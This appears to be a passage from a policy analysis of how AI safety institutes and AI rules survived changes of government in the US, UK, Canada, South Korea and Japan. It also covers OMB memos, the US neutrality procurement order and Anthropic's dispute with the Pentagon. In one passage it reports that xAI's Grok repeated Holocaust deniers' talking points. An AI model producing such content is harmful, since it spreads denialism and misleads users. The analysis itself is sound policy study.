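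The reply is convincing for rules on testing, security and disclosure. When a developer tests a model more carefully to satisfy the AI Office, American users get a safer product and lose almost nothing, except perhaps some time before release. The reply is less convincing for rules about what a model may say. If a developer trained its only model to avoid content that is illegal in Europe but protected by the First Amendment, Americans would lose something they had chosen to keep, and only the company could decide to leave Europe. These rules most need American consent, but they are also the easiest to confine to Europe, because developers can usually filter content there alone.

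## What happened to AI oversight bodies when governments changed in other countries

No national AI institute seems to have closed when its country changed government or leader between 2024 and 2026, even though a single election can lead to an institute's closure, unlike the EU's AI Act. Proposed AI laws did much worse over the same period, and some failed without anyone voting against them.

### Britain changes government, then prime minister

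Britain's AI Security Institute is the closest parallel to the US centre. It describes itself as a research organisation within the science department. It has no statute of its own, so the Labour government that replaced the Conservatives in July 2024 could have closed it by ministerial decision.

Labour had little reason to do so, because it wanted more AI oversight than the government it replaced. Its manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, had said in February 2024 that Labour would legally require AI companies to share their test results.

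Kyle changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" on 14 February 2025. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". The institute would work with the defence ministry's laboratory and set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change".

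When the institute opened in November 2023, the government listed bias and misinformation among the risks it would explore. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new focus on security a significant departure, but Ian Hogarth, whom the Conservatives had appointed and who still chaired the institute, replied in effect that it had worked on security from the start. The early published tests support Hogarth's account, since they were mostly about hacking, biology and safeguards. The change of focus therefore affected what the institute might have gone on to study more than what its staff were doing.

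The timing also makes it doubtful that the British election caused the change. Labour had been in power for seven months by then, but Trump had revoked Biden's order less than four weeks earlier, and Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration.

Labour's promised law never appeared. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for Parliament, the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, The Independent reported. In November 2024 Kyle said the bill would make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which would have given it some distance from ministers. The Guardian reported the following February that the government had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with Trump's administration.

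Members of Parliament kept asking whether the AI Security Institute would get statutory powers. In July 2025 a minister told one questioner in a written answer that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems, and a question in October about binding regulatory functions got much the same reply (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The next King's Speech, in May 2026, again left out an AI bill (Jones, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, 2026).

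Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister that summer, the institute's second change of prime minister in about two years. By October it had over a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), compared with just over 30 researchers shortly before the 2024 election. Later that month, HM Treasury promised it an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is more than the £100 million it started with, but the announcement doesn't say what period the new money covers, so annual budgets are hard to compare.

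The same package included £100 million for a separate AI biosecurity laboratory, with up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, so part of Britain's new security capacity will depend on free use of models from two companies that the institute tests.

On 30 November Burnham read a committee of MPs parts of a letter in which the institute warned that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. The prime minister credited the Conservative Rishi Sunak with founding the institute and called it "a global asset", according to the transcript published by the Labour MP who had asked about it (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Trump seems unlikely to thank Biden for the US centre in the same way. Burnham's government had also just paid for the institute's expansion.

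Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI and offered the institute's expertise to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks. For now, he is asking the companies to cooperate. Narayan promised in a speech to legislate "wherever necessary", but *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found the government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. Burnham hopes for an international agreement by the G20 summit he will host in Manchester in November 2027. Judging by the prime minister's first four months, that timetable could shift dramatically, according to Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026).

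### Canada loses a bill and keeps its institute

Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, a larger privacy bill. The Act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, and created a commissioner to help enforce those duties.

On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament was prorogued, which ended the session and killed the bills still before it. These included C-27, according to DLA Piper's *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again* (2025). Two and a half years of parliamentary work on the bill ended that day, for reasons unrelated to AI.

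Mark Carney, another Liberal, became prime minister in March and won an election in April. He could have brought back the act, which critics in the technology industry had feared would be stricter than the EU's. But DLA Piper's *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026) found no sign that his government intends to do so in the plan it published in June 2026. The government now expects to deal with AI through several narrower laws, on subjects such as privacy and online safety.

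An earlier online safety bill also did not survive the change of leader, but ministers had introduced a new one by the time the law firm wrote. The prorogation ended the AI act, but it doesn't explain why the act was not revived, since a government can bring back a lapsed bill if it wants to.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute did not depend on the bill. The industry department had opened it in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, so it was four months old when Carney took over. His government kept the institute and its name. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that the 2026 strategy pledged C$50 million to expand it. If all of that is new money, it would roughly double the original budget. The institute is to track emerging risks and publish evaluations of models, but it gained no power to make developers hand over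 a model.

A third Canadian instrument, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, has a different legal basis from the other two. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that manages the federal administration, issued it in 2019 under its existing powers. Departments must assess an automated system's likely effects before using it, tell people when it helps decide their case, and give them a way to challenge the result. The directive remained in force under Carney. Like the American OMB memos, it binds only the government, but Canada has kept the requirement to notify individuals, which Trump's officials dropped.

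Carney's government has also published a register of the AI systems that federal departments use. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a study that found people can look up a system in the register but can't use the register to appeal against the system's decisions.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea is the clearest case outside the United States of an AI law followed by a change of governing party. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching the conservative president, Yoon Suk Yeol, for declaring martial law. Despite the country's worst political crisis in decades, 260 of the 264 members present voted for the act. Lee Jae-myung of the liberal Democratic Party won the presidency in June 2025, before the act came into force.

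Colorado and the EU both postponed the most demanding duties in their AI laws before those duties took effect. In South Korea, a legislator from Lee's party proposed delaying the regulatory parts of the act by three years. The government instead let the act take effect on schedule, on 22 January 2026, but said it would not impose fines for at least a year. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), so the act puts little financial pressure on a large developer even after the grace period.

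Most of the act promotes the AI industry, which helps explain the lopsided vote. It also requires safety measures for models trained with very large amounts of computing, and it gives the country's AI safety institute a basis in law. The institute had opened inside a state-funded research laboratory in November 2024, about six months before Lee took office. It gained legal protection under a president from the opposing party, which had helped pass the law.

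A South Korean AI bill lapsed in May 2024 when the National Assembly's term ended. Members of the new Assembly reintroduced the idea almost at once and passed a bill within seven months.

Japan changed leaders twice while the Liberal Democratic Party stayed in power. Fumio Kishida's government opened an AI safety institute inside an existing technology agency in February 2024. Shigeru Ishiba succeeded Kishida that October, and Sanae Takaichi followed a year later. Under Ishiba, parliament passed an AI law that created a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister. The law allows officials to investigate harmful uses and advise companies but contains no penalties. Takaichi's government then planned to double the institute's staff of about 30, with a long-term goal of about 200. If the figures hold, a leader well to the right of Kishida will have enlarged the institute his government opened.

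### Bodies that lasted and bills that did not

The table has no column for abolition because none of the governments in it abolished its institute. The "Converted" column is based on each institute's listed purposes. The table includes France's institute, which the government created in January 2025 as a partnership of existing public bodies, because France has also had a change of prime minister.

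| Change of government or leader | Legal basis of the institute | Political distance | Renamed | Converted | Grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, January 2025 | Commerce Department's existing powers | Opposing party, hostile to the old AI policy | Yes, twice | Yes, towards security and competition | Larger budget requested, not yet passed |
| United Kingdom, July 2024 | Ministers' decision | Opposing party, wanted more AI rules | Yes | Partly, towards security and crime | Yes, in staff |
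| United Kingdom, summer 2026 | The same | Same party | No | No, though with a larger international role | Yes, £120 million promised |
| Canada, March 2025 | Department's decision | Same party | No | Little | Yes, C$50 million pledged |
| South Korea, June 2025 | Research laboratory; statute from January 2026 | Opposing party, had voted for the AI law | No change apparent | No change apparent | Gained a statutory basis |
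| Japan, October 2024 and October 2025 | Existing agency's decision | Same party | No | No | Planned, from about 30 staff |
| France, September 2025 | Government decision | Both prime ministers from the president's camp | No | No | Unclear |

The record of proposed laws is much worse.

| Proposal | Political change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| UK private member's bill for an AI authority | Election called, May 2024 | Lapsed; a new version has not become law |
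| UK government bill on the most powerful models | None after the promise of July 2024, until Burnham | Never introduced |
| Canada's AI and Data Act | Trudeau's resignation | Lapsed |
| EU directive on liability for AI harm | New Commission, same president | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| Australia's compulsory rules for high-risk AI | None | Dropped in December 2025 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Passed between an impeachment and an election | In force |
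| Japan's AI law | Passed between two changes of leader | In force |

Five of the seven proposals failed, while all six institutes survived. The comparison favours the institutes, because most private members' bills fail whoever governs. A bill also needs enough people to keep pushing it through every stage before time runs out, while an institute continues unless somebody closes it.

The two proposals that passed require the least of companies. The institutes also survived, which suggests that governments find it easy to keep a body that tests AI but hard to give it any power. Britain is the clearest example. Its institute gained money and staff under two prime ministers, neither of whom gave it statutory powers.

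Australia did much the same without any change of government, so alternation between parties can't explain its retreat. Its Labor government proposed compulsory "guardrails" for high-risk AI in September 2024 and won re-election in May 2025. That November it announced a new AI safety institute, and a week later it published a national plan that relied on existing laws instead of the guardrails.

A failed bill is weaker evidence of a ratchet than a repealed law, because it leaves the existing rules unchanged. Canada imposes no fewer duties on AI developers than it did in 2022, but it lost two and a half years and perhaps some legislators' willingness to try again.

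### How typical the United States is

The Trump administration treated its testing body much as other new governments treated theirs. It kept the US centre, renamed it and shifted its focus towards security. Britain had done the same nearly four months earlier, under a party that wanted more AI regulation. Removing "safety" from the name is therefore weak evidence of hostility to oversight.

The US case is unusual because Trump ended a compulsory reporting duty that was already in force. None of the other countries in the table had such a duty on frontier developers when its government changed. Testers at the American centre also faced possible mass dismissal, a series of directors left, and publication stopped. Britain's institute also lacked a permanent director in December 2025, when Adam Beaumont was serving as interim director, but it was growing and publishing at the time.

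The more basic difference is that no institute outside the United States has yet faced a government that campaigned against its country's AI policy, which is the situation the ratchet claim is about. Outside the United States, only Britain and South Korea changed governing party while they had an institute. In Britain, Labour wanted stronger rules than the Conservatives, and in South Korea, Lee's party had voted for the AI Basic Act.

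The follow-up period is also too short to show much about how durable the institutes are. Counting from each country's first change of government or leader in the table to December 2026, the six institutes have survived for a combined total of about eleven years. Lewis's study of American agencies implies a closure risk of about 4 percent a year, and at that rate there would be a 64 percent chance of seeing no closures. We would therefore expect this record even if the institutes were no more resilient than ordinary agencies.

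Some of the institutes may have survived because closing them was not worth the trouble. Canada's and South Korea's were only months old when new leaders took office, and none of the six could stop a company from releasing a model. Small bodies that cost little and lack that kind of power attract little opposition. A licensing authority might be less likely to survive a change of government, but no country in the comparison had one.

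The six cases are also not independent, because the institutes share methods, their staff meet regularly, and their governments watch Washington and respond to the same hacking scares. The turn towards security happened in Britain after a change of party and in Canada without one. On 13 October 2026 the two countries renewed their 2024 partnership on the "science of AI safety" as a partnership on AI security, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). More capable models are at least as likely as elections to have caused the turn towards security.

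### The international network without American leadership

The United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election victory. The members were nine countries and the European Commission. In their mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2024), they aimed for "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety".

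The network survived the American change of policy under a new name. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the same ten members, including the United States. Narayan described the network's purpose as building trust, which the announcement links to wider adoption of AI, an aim the Trump administration could share.

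Under the narrower mission, the network's members met in Seoul in the summer of 2026 and completed their first joint guidance, which is for outside organisations that test AI models. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to choose benchmarks, how to make two evaluations comparable, and how to draw out a model's full ability so that a test does not understate it. The guidance builds on a document from NIST, so American technical work still shapes the network even though Britain runs it.

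Members also published their own papers. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should disclose as much as they can about their methods and purpose, and withhold only dangerous details, such as test questions on biological weapons. The US centre stopped publishing at about the same time. The network can recommend such openness to the centre but cannot require it.

Some of the most sensitive cooperation may now happen outside the testing network. Under their renewed partnership, Britain and Canada plan to exchange sensitive reporting on AI through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They will also consider staff exchanges and coordinated tests. Japan, South Korea, France, Singapore and Kenya belong to the network but not to the alliance, so they could keep attending the network's meetings without seeing the most important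 findings.

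## Which values survive repeated reversals

The American, British and Canadian institutes all turned towards security, although their governments disagreed about regulation. According to the entrenchment claim, repeated reversals would fix such shared purposes in place. In the simplest version, each new government deletes what it dislikes in its predecessor's AI policy, so after a few changes of power only what both sides accept remains.

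Provisions that survive a reversal can look harder to delete than they are. Suppose a policy has ten provisions. A hostile government dislikes five of them and has an 80 percent chance of deleting each, against a 10 percent chance for each of the others. On average it keeps 55 percent of the policy. If another government with the same tastes later reviews what remains, it keeps about 77 percent. The rate rises because most of the disliked provisions have already gone, not because any provision has become harder to delete.

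Entrenchment also requires that surviving one hostile government make a provision safer under the next. The provision might lose its association with one party, or agencies might build routines around it. Without such an effect, and if the parties' preferences stay the same, the first two changes of power will remove most of the vulnerable provisions, and later ones will remove few more.

### The 2024 and 2025 memos compared

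Two OMB memos on federal use of AI are the best material for a test. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, set the rules under Biden. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, replaced it about a year later under Trump.

| Subject | March 2024 memo | April 2025 memo |
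|---|---|---|
| Public inventory of AI uses | Yearly | Yearly |
| Chief AI officer in each agency | Required | Required, with more emphasis on adoption |
| Testing, impact assessment and independent review | Required by December 2024 | Required by April 2026 |
| AI that fails the minimum practices | Agency must stop using it | Agency must stop using it |
| Human review and appeal | Where practicable | When appropriate |
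| Notice to people harmed by an AI-assisted decision | Required | Dropped |
| Choosing a human instead of AI | Where practicable | Dropped, except in some pilots |
| Discrimination | Reduce unlawful discrimination, harmful bias and loss of equity | Reduce unlawful discrimination |
| Consultation | Affected communities, including underserved ones | A way for users and the public to send feedback |

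Much of the wording in the Biden and Trump memos is identical. They define AI in the same way, so they cover the same systems, and both let an agency waive a rule if following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. Friedler and Selbst put the Biden memo at about 14,700 words and the Trump memo at about 9,700, but warn that some of the cuts may be mere editing.

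The inventories are weak evidence of a filter because a statute requires them. The AI officers are better evidence because Trump's officials kept the post after he revoked the Biden order that created it. At least 57 agencies had appointed an officer by July 2024, according to Brookings. Trump's officials did change the job, however. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the officers as "change agents and AI advocates". They still have to check that risky systems meet the minimum practices, but they no longer have to promote equity and inclusion in how their agencies govern AI.

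A duty can stay in the text without anyone carrying it out on time. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, recounts that the government's inventory, which listed 2,133 uses of AI, disappeared from its AI website soon after Trump returned to office. The 2025 memo kept the yearly requirement, but the November deadline passed without any publication, and the combined list was still incomplete the following March. Delay was not new. OMB's first guidance was due in June 2021 and appeared in March 2024, under a president who favoured it. (Hickok's organisation had lobbied for the guidance and the inventories.)

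Agencies had been required to follow the minimum practices for only seven weeks when Trump took office, and the new memo postponed the deadline by 16 months.

The 2025 memo kept civil rights but dropped equity. The 2024 memo listed the qualities of a government decision that AI could undermine, including its "efficacy, safety, equitableness, fairness". The 2025 memo repeats the list in the same order without "equitableness". Friedler and Selbst found that the words "equity" and "bias" no longer appear in the document. They think Trump's officials could not also remove civil rights, because the AI in Government Act and an order Trump himself signed in 2020 both protect them.

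The difference matters most for unintended discrimination. Suppose a fraud detector inadvertently flags one ethnic group's claims far more often than other groups' claims. The 2024 memo required the agency to look for such disparities and reduce any that caused harmful bias, even if they were legal. The 2025 memo directs agencies to look for violations of civil rights law. Later that month, Trump declared that the doctrine of disparate impact, which can treat unintended disparities as discrimination, was unconstitutional. Friedler and Selbst call this a misstatement of the law, but officials who follow the president's view will find fewer problems to fix.

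The loss of notice weakens the surviving right of appeal, because people who don't know that AI helped decide their case may not think to ask for human review. The 2025 memo mentions notice and opting out only for pilot projects, which are exempt from the minimum practices, and then only "when possible".

### What the presidents' orders were for

Biden's 2023 order listed eight principles, including safety and security, innovation, support for workers, consumer protection, privacy, and equity and civil rights. In his January 2025 order, Trump called for American dominance in AI as a way to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". His June 2026 order has both innovation and security in its title, and its testing provisions concern hacking.

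Security and innovation appear in all three, while support for workers and consumer protection are prominent only in Biden's. This comparison exaggerates how much was dropped, because an order about hacking has little reason to mention consumers. Equity was more clearly dropped, since Trump also used his first day to revoke Biden's separate equity orders, one of which had supplied the 2024 memo's definition of algorithmic discrimination. The main addition was ideological neutrality, which had no equivalent in Biden's list.

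Attention to the risk that AI might escape human control has not depended only on which administration is in power. Biden's order named the risk. Trump's officials neglected it in 2025 but returned to it in the September 2026 accord, after a new scare and without an election in between.

### How bias returned with another meaning

Bias was missing from the April 2025 memo but became the subject of a presidential order three months later. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) allows agencies to buy only large language models (the systems behind chatbots) that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids it to slant answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan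 judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

The order criticizes a model for changing the race or sex of popes and Vikings when users asked for pictures. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a similar failure by Google's Gemini that may have occurred because its developers overcorrected for racial bias. The two meanings of bias can therefore conflict, since a developer that tries to stop a model from drawing only white people may cause it to produce historically inaccurate images.

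Agencies enforce the principles through contracts. If a vendor breaks them and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) provided detailed instructions in December, three weeks late. Agencies must ask vendors for documentation of the model, its acceptable use policy and a way for users to report violations. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, the standing instructions that shape the model's answers, and any changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules.

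OMB's version of the neutrality principle leaves out the words "such as DEI", so a later Democratic government could apply the same sentence to a chatbot it thought leaned right. That makes the wording more likely to survive a change of party, although the new government might use it to seek the opposite result. Unless OMB's director extends them, the instructions will expire after two years, in December 2027, before any successor to Trump can decide whether to keep them.

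The order's opponents dispute that it is neutral. Democratic senator Ed Markey urged AI companies to fight it, calling it an unconstitutional use of the government's buying power to impose political views. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that "political bias" and "truthfulness" are so open to dispute that the order lets officials discipline developers whose models treat social identity in progressive ways. Enforcement so far gives critics some support. Hickok's organisation and others complained that xAI's chatbot Grok had repeated the talking points of Holocaust deniers, but in March 2026 Grok was still available on a military platform that serves more than three million people.

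Procurement could entrench neutrality if developers changed the models they sell to everyone. Brookings thought in 2025 that federal purchasing rules might spread to the private market, since vendors rarely keep separate standards for public and private customers. But separate versions are easy to make when they differ only in political slant. A developer can give the government's copy its own standing instructions without retraining the model, much as it can add a filter for European users. It can also meet part of the neutrality principle by disclosing those instructions. Agencies have to amend existing contracts only where practicable, and most large developers already had federal contracts when the guidance appeared.

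No published study seems to have measured whether the order changed any model. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reported that research by Stanford's Hoover Institution found a left-wing slant in all the major models. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) tested the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and others on political questions. Such tests describe models at one time, so they cannot show what the order did. A researcher would need to put the same questions to versions released before and after July 2025, and compare developers that sell to the government with those that do not. Even then, a company might have changed its model to please conservative customers rather than to win federal contracts.

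### When a government keeps the body and changes its purpose

Conversion, or giving an existing institution a new purpose, can also entrench values. In their 2010 essay *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, the political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen explained when conversion is likely and compared it with three other kinds of change. In displacement, new rules replace old ones. In layering, new rules are added to old ones. In drift, the rules stay the same while circumstances change their effect.

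Which of these happens depends on whether defenders of the old arrangement can block change and on how much room the rules leave for interpretation.

| | Little room for interpretation | Much room for interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can block change | Layering | Drift |
| Defenders cannot block change | Displacement | Conversion |

The theory fits what happened in 2025 quite well. Biden's reporting duty had exact thresholds and few defenders able to save it, so Trump removed it outright. The US centre was just as vulnerable, but its work of evaluating AI and developing standards could serve almost any purpose, so Trump's officials converted it instead. However, this is a weak test of the theory, because there are only two cases and everyone already knew about them.

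Conversion could entrench security in particular. The centre's testers now work with intelligence agencies and know how to measure hacking ability. If a later government wanted them to look for discrimination, it would have to hire other specialists and find other partners, while continuing the security work would require neither. But conversion is easy to repeat while the centre's duties remain this broad, and the organisation may therefore be more firmly established than any of its current purposes.

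By Mahoney and Thelen's reasoning, a detailed statute with strong supporters in Congress would make layering more likely than conversion. A president could then add duties to the centre but would struggle to remove existing ones.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

Companies' own policies can preserve a value that public rules do not protect reliably. Hickok quotes the government admitting that its shared AI platform has no "guardrails beyond those provided by our model providers". The largest gap is in defence, because both OMB memos exempt national security systems.

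The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which OMB cited under both Biden and Trump, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It has outlasted several changes of party, perhaps because each administration can decide what is appropriate.

In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The following January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to ensure that AI contracts allowed "any lawful use". Anthropic would not give up two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets without a human. It argued that its models were not reliable enough for such weapons, and that the law had fallen behind what AI can learn about people from data the government can legally buy. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use and that a supplier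 should not decide how the armed forces operate.

On 27 February 2026, Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Congress wrote the laws behind such labels to guard against sabotage and spying by foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon the same day. It said that its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, but it accepted the principle that the Pentagon could use its technology for any lawful purpose.

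Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's instruction and the label imposed under one statute. She found that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public, which would violate the First Amendment. She also accepted that the Pentagon could buy from someone else. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label imposed under the other statute while it considered the case. The court gave more weight to the military's control of its AI supply during a conflict than to one company's financial losses.

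Neither of these early rulings settled whether a company should be able to set such limits. The Pentagon's argument has democratic force because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but not to treat a domestic critic as a potential saboteur.

A president cannot revoke a company's policy, and Anthropic kept its limits even though doing so hurt the company considerably. But the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI within a day, and Anthropic could change its own policy without anyone else's approval. Such private rules protect a value reliably only if every capable supplier adopts them or Congress turns them into law.

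### Other reasons why provisions survive

Both parties may have kept the same provisions because they work. An agency that does not know which AI systems it uses cannot manage them, whoever is president. Friedler and Selbst point out that Microsoft and the Government Accountability Office, neither of which comes under new control after an election, have produced similar instruments for managing AI risk.

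Canada is a useful comparison because the Liberals have governed throughout the life of its directive on automated decisions. Departments fill in a questionnaire that produces a risk score, and riskier systems need approval from more senior officials. Canada adopted impact assessments, human oversight and appeals without any change of party, so repeated reversals aren't needed to explain why the American versions survived. But Canada also kept the duty to notify individuals, which the United States lost. Reversals therefore seem to better explain what the United States lost than what it kept.

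Some continuity came from the officials themselves. Lynne Parker worked on White House AI policy under Trump, Biden and then Trump again. Friedler and Selbst suggest that officials may also have wanted to avoid drafting another memo and taking public comments on it.

There have also been too few reversals to show a pattern. The inventories have survived two changes of party, in 2021 and 2025, but the AI officers and the minimum practices have survived only one. Ideological neutrality has not yet been tested under a president who opposes it, and cannot be before January 2029. The dozens of provisions in a memo are not separate tests, because the same few officials decided which of them to keep.

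Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish inventories, which help a government see its own systems, from notice, which helps the people affected to challenge them. Which rules survive might therefore depend on whom they help, with a government of either party keeping those useful to itself and dropping those that let others question its decisions. The survival of appeals counts against this explanation, although the 2025 memo lets agencies rely on appeal procedures they already had.

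Values dropped from federal policy can reappear in state policy. Colorado's replacement AI law still requires that people be told about automated decisions. North Carolina directs its agencies to notify people whom their AI may affect, but Gaikwad and colleagues found that this gives nobody an enforceable right. The federal preemption proposals they reviewed exempt state governments' own purchases, so states could probably keep rules like North Carolina's even if Congress overrode their laws on AI developers. Congress could also require notice by statute.

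### Shared topics and shared values

Bias has survived as a topic of AI oversight from Biden to Trump, but not as a shared value. Both administrations use the word and want vendors to test for it. One way to tell a shared value from a shared topic is to ask whether both would object to the same AI system. Biden's officials would have objected to a fraud detector that flags one ethnic group too often, while Trump's might see no violation in it. Trump's officials object to a chatbot with progressive views built into it, which no rule in the 2024 memo covered.

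Security comes closer to a shared value. Biden and Trump both treated a model that could help attackers break into a power network as a danger the government should know about, but they disagreed about whether to compel developers to report such models. Even this agreement may owe more to models' growing ability to hack than to the two changes of power.

A shared topic still makes rebuilding easier. If a president in 2029 wanted agencies to notify people again, the AI officers would still be there to do the work. If they had kept their inventories up to date, they would already know which systems make decisions about people.
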